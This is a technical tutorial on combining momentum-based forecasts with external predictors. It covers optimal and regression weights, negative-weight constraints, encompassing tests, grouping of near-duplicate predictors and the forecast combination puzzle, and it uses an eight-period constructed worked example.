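# Combining a momentum forecast with external predictors

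## The task and its terms

Forecast combination means making one forecast from several, usually as a weighted sum. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to at least 1906, when Francis Galton noticed that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. The technical literature grew out of a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger on how to weight a pair of forecasts. Forecasters now routinely combine forecasts in economics, energy, retail and epidemiology.

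One common version of the task starts from momentum. A momentum signal is a predictor built only from the recent movement of the target series, the one the forecaster wants to predict. An external predictor comes from outside that series: an interest rate, say, or the time of day. A trader who follows trends usually has some of each and needs a single number to act on. Christensen, Turner and Godsill (2020), in *Hidden Markov Models Applied To Intraday Momentum Trading With Side Information*, call this the "signal combination problem" and list four families of solution:

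- Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the right one, given the data and a prior.
- Frequentist model averaging does without prior probabilities and chooses the weights by an estimate of forecast error.
- Expert tracking treats every forecast as an "expert" and moves weight, after each outcome, towards the experts with the smaller losses.
- Filtering treats whatever is hidden and changing (a trend, or the weights themselves) as something to re-estimate with each new observation.

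They add their own candidate, a hidden Markov model in which the external predictors change the probability of moving from one trend to another.

The distinction between momentum and outside information is a little blurry. One of the study's two outside predictors is a volatility ratio, recent volatility divided by volatility over a longer window, computed from the same price series that is being forecast. It counts as outside information because it measures the size of recent moves, not their direction.

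Some notation will serve for all the methods. The forecast origin, $T$, is the moment at which the forecaster makes the forecast, and only data available by then may enter it. The outcome is $y_{T+1}$, the forecast is $\hat y_{T+1}$, and the error is outcome minus forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The loss is the squared error unless another is named. With two forecasts and a weight $w$ on the first, the combined forecast is

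$$\hat y^{c}_{T+1} = w\,\hat y^{(1)}_{T+1} + (1-w)\,\hat y^{(2)}_{T+1}.$$

Because the weights sum to one, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors, $e^{c} = w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$. Errors of opposite sign therefore offset each other, while errors of the same sign are only averaged. The optimal weights minimise the expected squared error, and in practice the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors.

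Model selection is the special case of forecast combination in which the forecast with the best past score gets a weight of one and the others get zero. Wang and colleagues object that no single model is likely to match the process behind a real series, so searching for the "best" one ignores uncertainty about the data, the parameters and the form of the model. They also distinguish forecast combination from model averaging, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. Model averaging weights the forecasts of several fitted models to account for uncertainty about which model is right. Forecast combination can use forecasts from any source, including surveys and expert judgment as well as regressions.

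### From a signal to a forecast

Two signals must be forecasts of the same quantity, over the same horizon and in the same units, before they can be weighted. Neither an interest rate of 4 percent nor a twelve-point gap between two moving averages is a forecast of next month's return.

The simpler of the two standard ways to build a momentum signal is to use the trailing return, the average return over some past window. *Momentum Turning Points* (Garg, Goulding and colleagues, 2019) uses a 12-month window for a slow signal and a 1-month window for a fast one. Its trading rule uses only the sign of the trailing return, buying if the return is zero or more and otherwise selling short, which is a bet that the price will fall.

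The other way is to take the difference of two moving averages, one fast and one slow. Sepp and Lucic (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems*, describe the exponentially weighted average that most trend followers use. Each new average is a blend of the latest value and the previous average,

$$L_t = (1-\nu)\,y_t + \nu\,L_{t-1}, \qquad \nu = 1 - \frac{2}{\text{span}+1}.$$

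In an exponential moving average, the newest value gets half the weight with a span of 3 periods and 0.8 percent with a span of 250. Subtracting the slow, long-span average from the fast, short-span one gives a positive result when recent values are above their longer-run level. Gerald Appel developed the best-known version, moving-average convergence-divergence, in the 1970s.

Trailing-return momentum and moving-average signals are closely related because a gap between price averages is a weighted sum of past price changes. For example, the current price minus its average over the last three periods, including the current one, equals $(2r_t + r_{t-1})/3$, where $r_t$ is the latest price change. *Which Trend Is Your Friend?* (Levine and Pedersen, 2016) shows that trailing-return momentum and moving-average crossovers are equivalent in their most general forms. The choice that matters is how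 fast the weights on older returns decline.

Either signal is worth something only if the past of the series bears on its future. Sepp and Lucic prove for the exponentially weighted system that the expected profit is positive when the long-run autocorrelation of returns is positive, even if returns have no average drift and tend to reverse over short horizons. (Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past.)

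Turning the signal into a forecast takes a regression of the outcome on the signal one period earlier:

$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, run one such regression for each predictor and estimate the coefficients using only past data. At origin $T$, the newest pair that can enter the fit is $(x_{T-1}, y_T)$, because the outcome paired with $x_T$ is not yet known. The forecast applies the fitted coefficients to the current signal, $\hat y_{T+1} = \hat a_T + \hat b_T x_T$. For a forecast $h$ periods ahead, the newest usable pair is $(x_{T-h}, y_T)$. Including later pairs is an easy coding mistake, and it makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

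Suppose the fit for an interest rate has an intercept of 3 and a slope of −0.5, so a rate of 4 gives a forecast of 1. The fit for a trailing return has an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5, so a trailing return of 2 gives a forecast of 1.2. The negative slope on the interest rate accounts for high rates going with low returns. Both forecasts are for the same outcome, so a weighted average of them is meaningful.

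The assumption of a straight-line relationship is doubtful for momentum. In Christensen and colleagues' experience with moving-average signals, the sign helped to predict returns, but the size of the signal did not help to predict the size of the move. A forecaster who finds the same can regress the outcome on the sign alone. For their outside predictors, Christensen and colleagues replaced straight lines with splines, which are smooth curves made of pieces joined at points called knots. They fitted these to one-minute returns on S&P 500 futures, re-estimating each curve from the previous 66 trading days. They gave the volatility curve six knots. Raising the number to 40 doubled its performance on the data used for fitting, but they judged that the gain was probably noise.

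### Turning points, changing relations and overlapping predictors

Momentum forecasts are least accurate just after a trend reverses, because the window behind the signal still includes returns from the old trend. Suppose a market has risen 1 percent a month for a year and then starts to fall 2 percent a month. After one month of falls, the 12-month average is still 0.75 percent. It reaches zero after four months and turns negative after five, so a trader on the 12-month rule holds the market through five falling months and loses about 10 percent.

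A 1-month signal would have turned after the first fall, but also after every chance bad month of the preceding rise. Garg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a shorter window misses fewer real turns but reacts to more false ones. When the slow and fast signals disagree, the market may be turning. In US stocks from 1969 to 2018, they disagreed in 35 percent of months. The market's average annualized return was 9.5 percent in the month after both signals pointed up and −7.7 percent in the month after both pointed down, so trends do carry information. The published version of the paper, *Momentum turning points* (Goulding, Harvey and Mazzoleni, 2023), estimates that US stock returns have both a persistent average and a lot of noise around it, which is roughly the condition under which neither a slow nor a fast signal is reliable.

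*Breaking bad trends* counts a turning point whenever an asset's slow and fast signals disagree. It finds across markets that the more turning points an asset goes through, the worse the risk-adjusted return from following its 12-month trend. The standard example is the rebound of March 2009. *Trend-Following Strategies via Dynamic Momentum Learning* (2021) recounts that 12-month momentum strategies were selling the stocks that move most with the market just before the market recovered strongly.

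One response is to detect a break in the trend directly, as *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion* (2021) does with a statistical changepoint detector. Another is to add information that does not come from the trend. In *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium*, Neely, Rapach and colleagues (2011) found that technical indicators, which, like momentum, are calculated from past market data, detected the typical fall in the premium on stocks near business-cycle peaks, while macroeconomic variables better detected the rise near troughs. Using both sets gave substantially larger gains out of sample (on data not used for fitting) than using either alone.

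A series or a relation is nonstationary when its statistical behaviour changes over time, and either can happen with an external predictor. If an interest rate drifts to a level it never reached in the fitting window, the regression has to extrapolate, but it may still be right. If the slope between the rate and returns has changed, the forecast is wrong even at familiar levels. Momentum forecasts have a similar problem during a reversal, when the link between the recent past and the next outcome temporarily changes sign. Wang and colleagues give such structural breaks as a common reason for combining forecasts, because models that adapt at different speeds go wrong at different times.

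Correlated predictors, such as two interest rates of different maturity, carry partly the same information. Forecasts based on them tend to have correlated errors, and by the identity above, the errors determine how much combining helps. Ideally the forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the outcome, but Wang and colleagues note that this seldom happens because most forecasters train similar methods on overlapping data, which produces forecasts that add little to one another.

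### Combining forecasts or combining predictors

A forecaster who has the predictors themselves, and not just somebody else's forecasts, could skip the weights and put everything into one regression:

$$y_{t+1} = a + b_1 x_{1,t} + b_2 x_{2,t} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Huang and Lee use "combining information" for putting the predictors into one regression, as opposed to "combining forecasts" from separate ones. Textbooks long favoured combining information. Robert Engle, Clive Granger and a co-author argued in 1984 that a forecaster who knows the models should combine their inputs rather than their forecasts. With unlimited data and the right predictors they are correct, because a joint regression estimates how much each predictor contributes once the others are accounted for, which separate regressions cannot do.

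With limited data the joint regression has to pay for its extra coefficients. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part of the outcome that nobody can predict, $k$ the number of predictors and $T$ the number of observations, its expected squared error is about $\sigma^2(1 + k/T)$. Each small regression estimates less and so pays less, but leaves something out, and the combined forecast inherits the omission as bias. Take two predictors with variance one, correlation $\rho$ and the same true slope $\theta$, and combine their forecasts with equal weights. The squared bias works out at

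$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^2 (1-\rho)(1-\rho^2).$$

At $\rho = 0$ this is $0.5\,\theta^2$. At $\rho = 0.8$ it is $0.036\,\theta^2$, about a fourteenth as much, because each predictor now carries most of the other's information about the outcome. Correlation between the predictors therefore makes combining forecasts look better relative to the joint regression, even though it reduces the gain from using two predictors instead of one.

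Simulations by Huang and Lee, with 100 observations for fitting and true slopes of 0.5, fit this pattern. When the noise was small (a standard deviation of 0.25), the equal-weight combination had nearly three times the squared error of the joint regression if the predictors were uncorrelated, but only 13 percent more if their correlation was 0.8. With correlated predictors, the two methods tied at a noise standard deviation of 1, and the combination's error was about 1 percent lower at 4.

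They also show that the combination can beat the joint regression at any sample size if that regression omits a relevant variable. In their simulations, however, the advantage was too small to matter much. In the design most favourable to the combination, with 1,000 observations, the advantage never reached 0.2 percent.

The joint regression performed less well on real data. Huang and Lee forecast the US equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 less the risk-free rate, using data from 1927 to 2003 and twelve predictors, including dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates, yield spreads and inflation. Their benchmark was the historical mean, which assumes the next premium will equal the past average. The numbers below are squared errors for forecasts one period ahead, divided by the benchmark's, so a value under 1 is an improvement. The last column is for a compromise that combines the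 twelve predictors into one summary factor (their first principal component) and regresses the premium on it.

| Forecasts | Number of forecasts | Equal-weight combination | One regression on all twelve | One regression on a summary factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, from 1969 | 420 | 0.982 | 1.010 | 1.000 |
| Monthly, from 1980 | 288 | 0.994 | 1.059 | 1.013 |
| Annual, from 1969 | 35 | 0.910 | 1.901 | 1.034 |
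| Annual, from 1980 | 24 | 0.983 | 1.998 | 1.250 |

For the annual forecasts from 1969, the joint regression estimated thirteen coefficients from 42 years of data, and its squared error was 90 percent higher than that of a plain average. The formula above gives a penalty nearer 30 percent. The formula is a rough approximation with so few observations per coefficient, but the gap is also consistent with relations that shifted between the fitting window and the forecast. The combination beat the benchmark in every row, but its margin on monthly data is under 2 percent and shrinks for the forecasts from 1980, and its 9 percent gain on annual data is based on 35 forecasts.

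None of the twelve predictors is a momentum signal, so the study applies to momentum only by analogy. The analogy seems fair when, as in the study, there are many weak predictors, a short sample and a noisy outcome. The joint regression may well work better for a forecaster with one momentum signal, one outside predictor and ten thousand observations.

### The worked data

The example below compares the methods on eight periods of made-up data, small enough to check by hand, with one reversal between periods 4 and 5. The momentum forecast is the mean of the last two outcomes, with the two outcomes before period 1 both set to 1. The other forecast comes from a single external predictor and is already in the same units as the outcome.

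| Period | Outcome | Momentum forecast | Squared error | Outside predictor's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −2 | 1.5 | 12.25 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
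| Total | | | 14.75 | | 8.00 |

Using the mean of the last two outcomes as the forecast fixes the intercept at 0 and the slope at 1. Four observations are far too few to estimate better values. Regressing the first four outcomes on the momentum signal gives a slope of −4/3, so the forecaster would predict smaller outcomes after larger ones.

Momentum has the smaller error in six of the eight periods and ties in one. It loses overall because of period 5, which accounts for 12.25 of its total of 14.75. The outside predictor is off by exactly 1 in every period, but it gets the direction of the reversal right. The example was built that way, so it isn't evidence about real predictors. The two errors have the same sign in six of the eight periods, so they cancel less than one might expect from such different forecasts.

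Model selection, which means always using the model with the lowest total squared error so far, does badly here. At the end of period 4 the total is 1.75 for momentum and 4.00 for the outside predictor, so the forecaster uses momentum in period 5 and incurs a squared error of 12.25. The totals are then 14.00 for momentum and 5.00 for the outside predictor, so the forecaster switches to the outside predictor for periods 6 to 8, when momentum would have been more accurate each time. Over periods 5 to 8, the total squared error is 15.25 for selection, 13.00 for momentum alone and 4.00 for the outside predictor alone.

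## Measuring what the outside predictors add to momentum

An outside predictor adds something to momentum if a weighted average of the two forecasts has a smaller expected squared error than momentum alone. How much it adds depends on the two error variances and on the correlation between the errors. Let $e_1$ be the momentum error and $e_2$ the outside predictor's error, and suppose that both average zero. The combined error is $we_1 + (1-w)e_2$, and its variance is

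$$\sigma_c^2 = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

As a function of $w$ this is a parabola with one lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight on momentum that Bates and Granger derived in 1969:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$. The outcome cancels in that difference, so the denominator is also the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. If the forecasts are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, and a small change in the estimates changes the weight a lot.

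The same gap determines how much combining helps. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the squared error of the combined forecast as the weighted average of the individual forecasts' squared errors minus a term for disagreement. For two forecasts, that term is $w(1-w)$ times their mean squared gap, where $w$ is the weight on one of them.

Putting $w^*$ back into the variance gives the gain over the better forecast. If $r$ is the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger, the proportional cut in error variance is

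$$\frac{(r-\rho)^2}{1 + r^2 - 2\rho r}.$$

The table gives this cut in percent, with the weight on the weaker forecast in brackets.

| Weaker forecast's error variance ÷ better forecast's | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 (0.50) | 25.0 (0.50) | 10.0 (0.50) | 2.5 (0.50) |
| 1.5 | 40.0 (0.40) | 11.8 (0.30) | 0.1 (0.04) | 15.5 (−0.95) |
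| 2 | 33.3 (0.33) | 5.4 (0.18) | 2.3 (−0.18) | 37.7 (−1.10) |
| 4 | 20.0 (0.20) | 0.0 (0.00) | 20.0 (−0.33) | 67.5 (−0.75) |

Combining helps little when the correlation is close to $r$, and not at all when the two are equal. The large gains at the bottom right all require a negative weight on the weaker forecast, and they are calculated as if the forecaster knew the variances and the correlation exactly.

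Forecasts of returns usually belong near the top right, because most of a month's return is unpredictable and that part is in both forecasts' errors. If the unpredictable part has a variance of 100 and each forecast adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.99. The best weights, a half each, then cut the error variance by only 0.5 percent, which is half the reduction that a perfect forecast of the predictable part would achieve.

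### Many forecasts, and weights from a regression

With $N$ forecasts, let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of error variances and covariances, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The weights that minimise the combined variance and sum to one are

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

At these weights, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one forecast's error had a lower covariance than the others, moving a little weight to that forecast would reduce the variance of the combined error. Equal weights are exactly optimal when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum, a condition that Feng and colleagues call the "Golden Criterion". For two forecasts, this means that their error variances are equal, whatever the correlation.

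The matrix has $N(N+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 3 for a pair but 91 for momentum and twelve outside predictors. The forecaster has to estimate all of them, and the estimation error makes the weights noisy, which is the main reason to have a simpler benchmark.

Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that regressing past outcomes on past forecasts gives the same weights, if the regression has no intercept and its coefficients are constrained to sum to one. They also proposed two looser versions, one that drops the constraint and one that also adds an intercept. Each version must fit the past at least as well as the one before it. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the differences.

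The looser versions have drawbacks. If the weights do not sum to one, the combined forecast's error includes a multiple of the outcome. When outcomes are autocorrelated, as users of momentum hope, the errors generally are too, leaving a pattern the forecaster could have used. The intercept removes average bias over the fitting period, but it is one more number to estimate.

### The worked example at the origin of period 5

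By the end of period 4, the squared errors sum to 1.75 for momentum and 4.00 for the outside predictor, and the products of the two errors sum to 2.50. These sums can stand in for the variances and the covariance, so the weight on momentum is

$$w = \frac{4 - 2.5}{1.75 + 4 - 2(2.5)} = \frac{1.5}{0.75} = 2.0,$$

and the weight on the outside predictor is −1.0. Over the first four periods these weights would have cut the total squared error from 1.75 to 1.00.

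For period 5, momentum forecasts 1.5 and the outside predictor forecasts −1, so the combined forecast is $2(1.5) - (-1) = 4$. The outcome is −2, which gives a squared error of 36, against 12.25 for momentum alone. The outside predictor correctly forecast a reversal, but its estimated weight was negative, so the combination forecast a stronger continuation of the trend. That weight was based on little evidence, because the two forecasts had never been more than 0.5 apart and the denominator, the sum of their squared gaps, was only 0.75.

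The two looser regressions do no better:

| Regression on periods 1 to 4 | Intercept | Weight on momentum | Weight on outside predictor | Total squared error, periods 1 to 4 | Squared error, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | none | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 36.00 |
| No constraint | none | 2.29 | −1.14 | 0.86 | 43.18 |
| No constraint, with intercept | 3.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 36.00 |

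With an intercept, the regression fits the past perfectly, because in each of the first four periods the outcome happened to equal 3 minus the outside predictor's forecast.

If the forecaster re-estimates the sum-to-one weights every period, the weight on momentum drops from 2.00 to −0.14 after the reversal, then rises to 0.05 and 0.11. The total squared error over periods 5 to 8 is 39.13, compared with 15.25 for model selection and 13.00 for momentum alone. Over all eight periods, the best fixed weight on momentum is 0.21, which the forecaster can only know afterwards. It gives a total squared error of 7.47, slightly below the outside predictor's 8.00.

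### Whether to allow negative weights

The weaker forecast gets a negative weight when the correlation between the errors is above the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. In the example, the correlation at the end of period 4 is 0.94 and the ratio is 0.66. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain why in *Too similar to combine?*. Above that threshold, the weaker forecast tends to miss on the same side as the better one, and by more. If the better forecast is 2 and the weaker one is 1, the outcome is probably above 2, so the best combined forecast is also above 2, further from the weaker one. When the correlation equals the ratio, the weaker forecast is like a copy of the better one with noise added, and its best weight is zero.

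Weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one always keep the combined forecast inside the range of the individual forecasts. This restriction matters because the outcome can fall outside that range. Radchenko and colleagues found that in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, GDP growth a year ahead fell outside the range of all the forecasts in 83 percent of periods, and unemployment did so in 37 percent. They also show that a negative weight can be right even when the errors are uncorrelated, if recent errors suggest that both forecasts are currently off in the same direction. This may well happen just after a reversal, when the trend has turned and a slow outside predictor has yet to respond.

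The argument against negative weights is that they are optimal exactly when the forecaster cannot estimate them well. In a regression of the outcome on two forecasts with correlation $\rho$, the variance of an estimated weight is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so it is about ten times as large at a correlation of 0.95 as at zero. When the two error variances are also close, a small change in the estimates can flip the sign of a large weight. In the survey data, unrestricted weights ranged from −30 to 25. Combinations using these weights had larger squared errors than a plain average in five of six cases, and the error for inflation a year ahead was nine times as large.

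Combinations estimated without negative weights beat the plain average in all six cases, by 2 to 30 percent. Zou and colleagues help explain this with a result from portfolio theory, which shows that the constraint has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances. In the worked example, it is equivalent to replacing the cross-product of 2.50 with 1.75 and the outside predictor's sum of 4.00 with 2.50. If the high covariance was partly due to chance, this corrects the estimates in the right direction. The weight on momentum becomes 1, the squared error in period 5 falls from 36 to 12.25, and the total over periods 5 to 8 falls from 39.13 to 14.91.

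Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, also favour weights between 0 and 1, accepting a small bias in return for a large cut in variance. Their data include a case where the restriction hurts. Some of the European electricity load forecasts they combined were trained on provisional figures and shared a bias relative to the settled figures, which weights between 0 and 1 could not remove.

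A compromise is to allow negative weights down to some limit. In one simulation by Radchenko and colleagues, the series tended to reverse each period, and one of the two forecasts was the last value. The true optimal weight on that forecast was −0.29. With 30 observations to estimate the weight, the best limit was −0.26, and cutting the weight off at zero was worse than leaving it unrestricted. On the survey data, they used past accuracy to choose a cap on the total absolute size of the weights. The gain over the plain average rose from 30 to 54 percent for unemployment one year ahead and from 2 to 13 percent two years ahead, while the other four gains changed by 3 points or less. The test covers only 16 quarters. A forecaster with one momentum signal and a short history probably does best to rule out negative weights, and to relax the limit only when there are enough past forecasts to test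 it.

### Testing whether momentum is enough

Momentum encompasses the outside predictor if the best weight on the outside predictor's forecast is zero. The forecaster can test this as follows, for forecasts one period ahead:

1. Collect $T$ pairs of past forecasts and compute the errors $e_1$ (momentum) and $e_2$ (outside predictor).
2. Regress $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$, which is the outside predictor's forecast minus the momentum forecast. The slope estimates the weight on the outside predictor.
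3. For each period compute $d_t = e_{1t}(e_{1t} - e_{2t})$. Its expected value is zero if the best weight on the outside predictor is zero.
4. Divide the mean of $d_t$ by its standard deviation (with divisor $T$) and multiply by $\sqrt{T-1}$.
5. Compare the result with the one-sided critical value of Student's $t$ distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. A large positive value is evidence that the outside predictor adds something.

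Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) found in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* that the usual $t$-test on the slope is unreliable when forecast errors are not normally distributed. Errors in return forecasts are seldom normally distributed, so steps 3 to 5 replace that test.

The factor $\sqrt{T-1}$ and the $t$ distribution correct for small samples. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, the factor becomes $\sqrt{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}$, and the variance of $d_t$ must include its autocovariances up to lag $h-1$. In simulations, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017, *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*) found that the one-period test rejects a true hypothesis about as often as it should, even with eight forecasts. With so few forecasts at six periods ahead, however, the estimated variance can be negative more than 40 percent of the time. For longer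 horizons, they recommend a variance estimator that averages the data's low-frequency variation and is always positive.

On all eight periods of the worked example, the statistic is 1.06, below the 5 percent critical value of 1.89. The test therefore does not reject the hypothesis that momentum encompasses the outside predictor, although the best weight on the outside predictor is 0.79. Period 5 accounts for 8.75 of the 9.25 total for $d_t$, and a single large value raises the standard deviation along with the mean. The reverse test, of whether the outside predictor encompasses momentum, has a statistic of 0.71 and also does not reject. When neither test rejects, the forecasts may be interchangeable or the sample may be too short, and here it is clearly too short.

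These tests generally have low power when gains are small. If adding the outside predictor cuts the squared error by a proportion $g$, the test statistic over $T$ forecasts is typically about $\sqrt{Tg}$. It then takes roughly $6.2/g$ forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting at the 5 percent level. A gain of 1 percent requires about 620 forecasts, and the 0.5 percent gain in the earlier returns example requires about 1,240 months, which is more than a century. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that a predictor of returns is useless.

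A rejection means that some fixed positive weight on the outside predictor would have reduced the squared error over the test period. It does not show that the outside predictor is more accurate than the momentum forecast, which requires a test that compares their accuracy. Weights estimated in advance may also fail to capture the gain, especially if the best weight changes over time, as it does in the example.

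The momentum forecast may also have the wrong scale. If it is always twice as large as it should be, mixing in almost any smaller forecast reduces the error, so the test can reject even if the outside predictor contains no information of its own. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, show that the test in step 2 can go wrong in this way when the forecasts do not make the best use of their own inputs. To fix this, they regress the outcome on an intercept and both forecasts, without constraining the weights, and test the coefficient on the outside predictor.

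The unconstrained regression is also more reliable with forecasts from estimated models. In simulations with twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting, the test on the difference of errors rejected a true null hypothesis about 14 percent of the time at a nominal 5 percent level. The unconstrained version did not over-reject in large samples. Neither version is valid without modification when one model contains the other, as when the forecaster compares a momentum regression with the same regression plus an interest rate.

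### Near-duplicate predictors

Two interest rates of similar maturity give almost the same forecast, so small changes in the estimated correlations can greatly change how the weight is divided between them. Suppose a momentum forecast and two interest-rate forecasts all have an error variance of 1, and the two interest-rate errors have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.5 with the momentum error. The optimal weights are 0.50 on momentum and 0.25 on each interest rate. If the correlations with momentum are instead 0.51 and 0.49, a gap that often arises by chance in fifty observations, the weights become 0.51 on momentum, −0.26 on the first interest rate and 0.75 on the second. The total weight on interest rates barely changes, but its division between them is now mostly noise. *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018) describes the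 same instability in regression weights as "bouncing betas".

An equal average of all three forecasts is stable but gives interest rates two thirds of the weight just because there are two of them. Adding a third similar rate would raise that to three quarters without providing any new information.

Combining in two stages avoids both problems. The forecaster first averages the forecasts within each group of near-duplicates, then estimates weights for the group averages. In the example, the forecaster averages the two interest-rate forecasts and estimates a single weight between that average and momentum, which comes out at 0.50. Momentum signals with similar windows should form a group for the same reason.

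There is less agreement on how to form the groups. Wang and colleagues describe a 2006 method that clusters forecasts by past accuracy, averages within each cluster and then estimates weights for the clusters. This usually puts near-duplicates together because their accuracy is similar, but it also groups unrelated forecasts that happen to be equally accurate, and averaging those prevents weighting them separately. Grouping by the correlation of past errors, or simply by subject, deals more directly with duplication. When there are very many forecasts, they can also be replaced with a few principal components. Wang and colleagues report that several studies did this and got better results than with ordinary regression weights.

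## Simple weights as the benchmark

The usual benchmark for a combination rule is the plain average of the forecasts. It uses no past errors, so it cannot fail the way the estimated weights did in period 5 of the worked example. Forecasters have found it surprisingly hard to beat.

### Rules that estimate little or nothing

With $N$ forecasts, equal weights give

$$\hat y^{c}_{T+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y^{(i)}_{T+1}.$$

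If every forecast has error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the equal-weight average of $N$ forecasts has error variance $\sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/N\right)$. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging cannot cut the variance by more than 20 percent, however many forecasts are included. The average suits a forecaster with a short record and no strong reason to trust one forecast over another. Wang and colleagues report that the average beat the individual methods in Makridakis's first large forecasting competition, which covered 1,001 series. An equal-weight combination also came third on the yearly series of the much later M4 competition.

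The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest forecasts and averages the rest. If $\hat y_{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat y_{(N)}$ are the sorted forecasts, it is

$$\frac{1}{N-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N-k}\hat y_{(i)}.$$

The median and the trimmed mean both limit the effect of a single extreme forecast, such as one from a regression that extrapolates to an interest rate outside the data used to fit it. The studies that Wang and colleagues review disagree on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. Trimming seems most useful when the forecasts differ widely.

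These two rules are awkward for a forecaster with a single momentum signal. With one momentum forecast and one outside forecast, the median equals the mean. With one momentum forecast and two near-identical interest-rate forecasts, the median is almost always one of the interest-rate forecasts, so momentum has little effect on the combined forecast. Averaging the two interest-rate forecasts first avoids this.

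The remaining simple rule weights each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error:

$$w_i = \frac{1/S_i}{\sum_j 1/S_j}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^{\,T-t}e_{i,t}^2.$$

With $\delta = 1$, all past errors count equally. With $\delta = 0.9$, an error from ten periods ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. For two forecasts, these weights come from the optimal-weight formula with the correlation set to zero, and with discounted errors if $\delta$ is below 1, so they lie between 0 and 1. Discounting helps when the relative accuracy of the forecasts changes, but it makes the weights noisier when relative accuracy is stable.

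When forecasting returns, inverse-error weights are nearly equal. Suppose the unpredictable part of the return has a variance of 100, and two forecasts add independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. Their squared errors average 101 and 102, so the better forecast gets a weight of 0.502, although its optimal weight is two thirds.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson published a comparison of many ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the combinations did well against single models, but that the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle. It is a puzzle because equal weights are one possible choice of weights, so the true optimal weights can never do worse than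 equal weights.

Estimated weights can. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited sample. They support this with simulations and a second look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the effect algebraically. For two unbiased forecasts the argument runs as follows:

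1. Write the estimated weight as its average value plus a chance deviation, $\hat w = \bar w + \Delta$.
2. The combined error is then $\bar w e_1 + (1-\bar w)e_2 + \Delta(e_1 - e_2)$. The first two terms are the error that a fixed weight $\bar w$ would give. The last term is new.
3. Suppose the forecaster estimated the weight on data independent of the errors to come. The new term is then uncorrelated with the rest, and the variances add:

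$$\mathrm{var}(e_c) = \sigma_c^2(\bar w) + \mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(e_1-e_2).$$

4. The added term doesn't depend on $\bar w$, so it lifts the whole curve of variance against weight. Equal weights stay on the lower curve. If the optimal weight is close to one half, the equal-weight point on the lower curve is below even the lowest point of the upper one.

In practice the weight and the forecasts usually come from overlapping data. The combination is then biased by the covariance between $\hat w$ and $e_1 - e_2$, even if neither forecast is biased on its own. Further terms can distort the curve, so that the textbook optimal weight is no longer the best target. The combination is also no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the best single forecast.

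Using one half instead of the optimal weight $w^*$ raises the variance of the combined forecast error by $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\,\mathrm{var}(e_1-e_2)$. Estimating the weight raises it by $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(e_1-e_2)$. Both increases share the factor $\mathrm{var}(e_1-e_2)$, so estimating the weight is better if its standard error is smaller than the distance between $w^*$ and one half.

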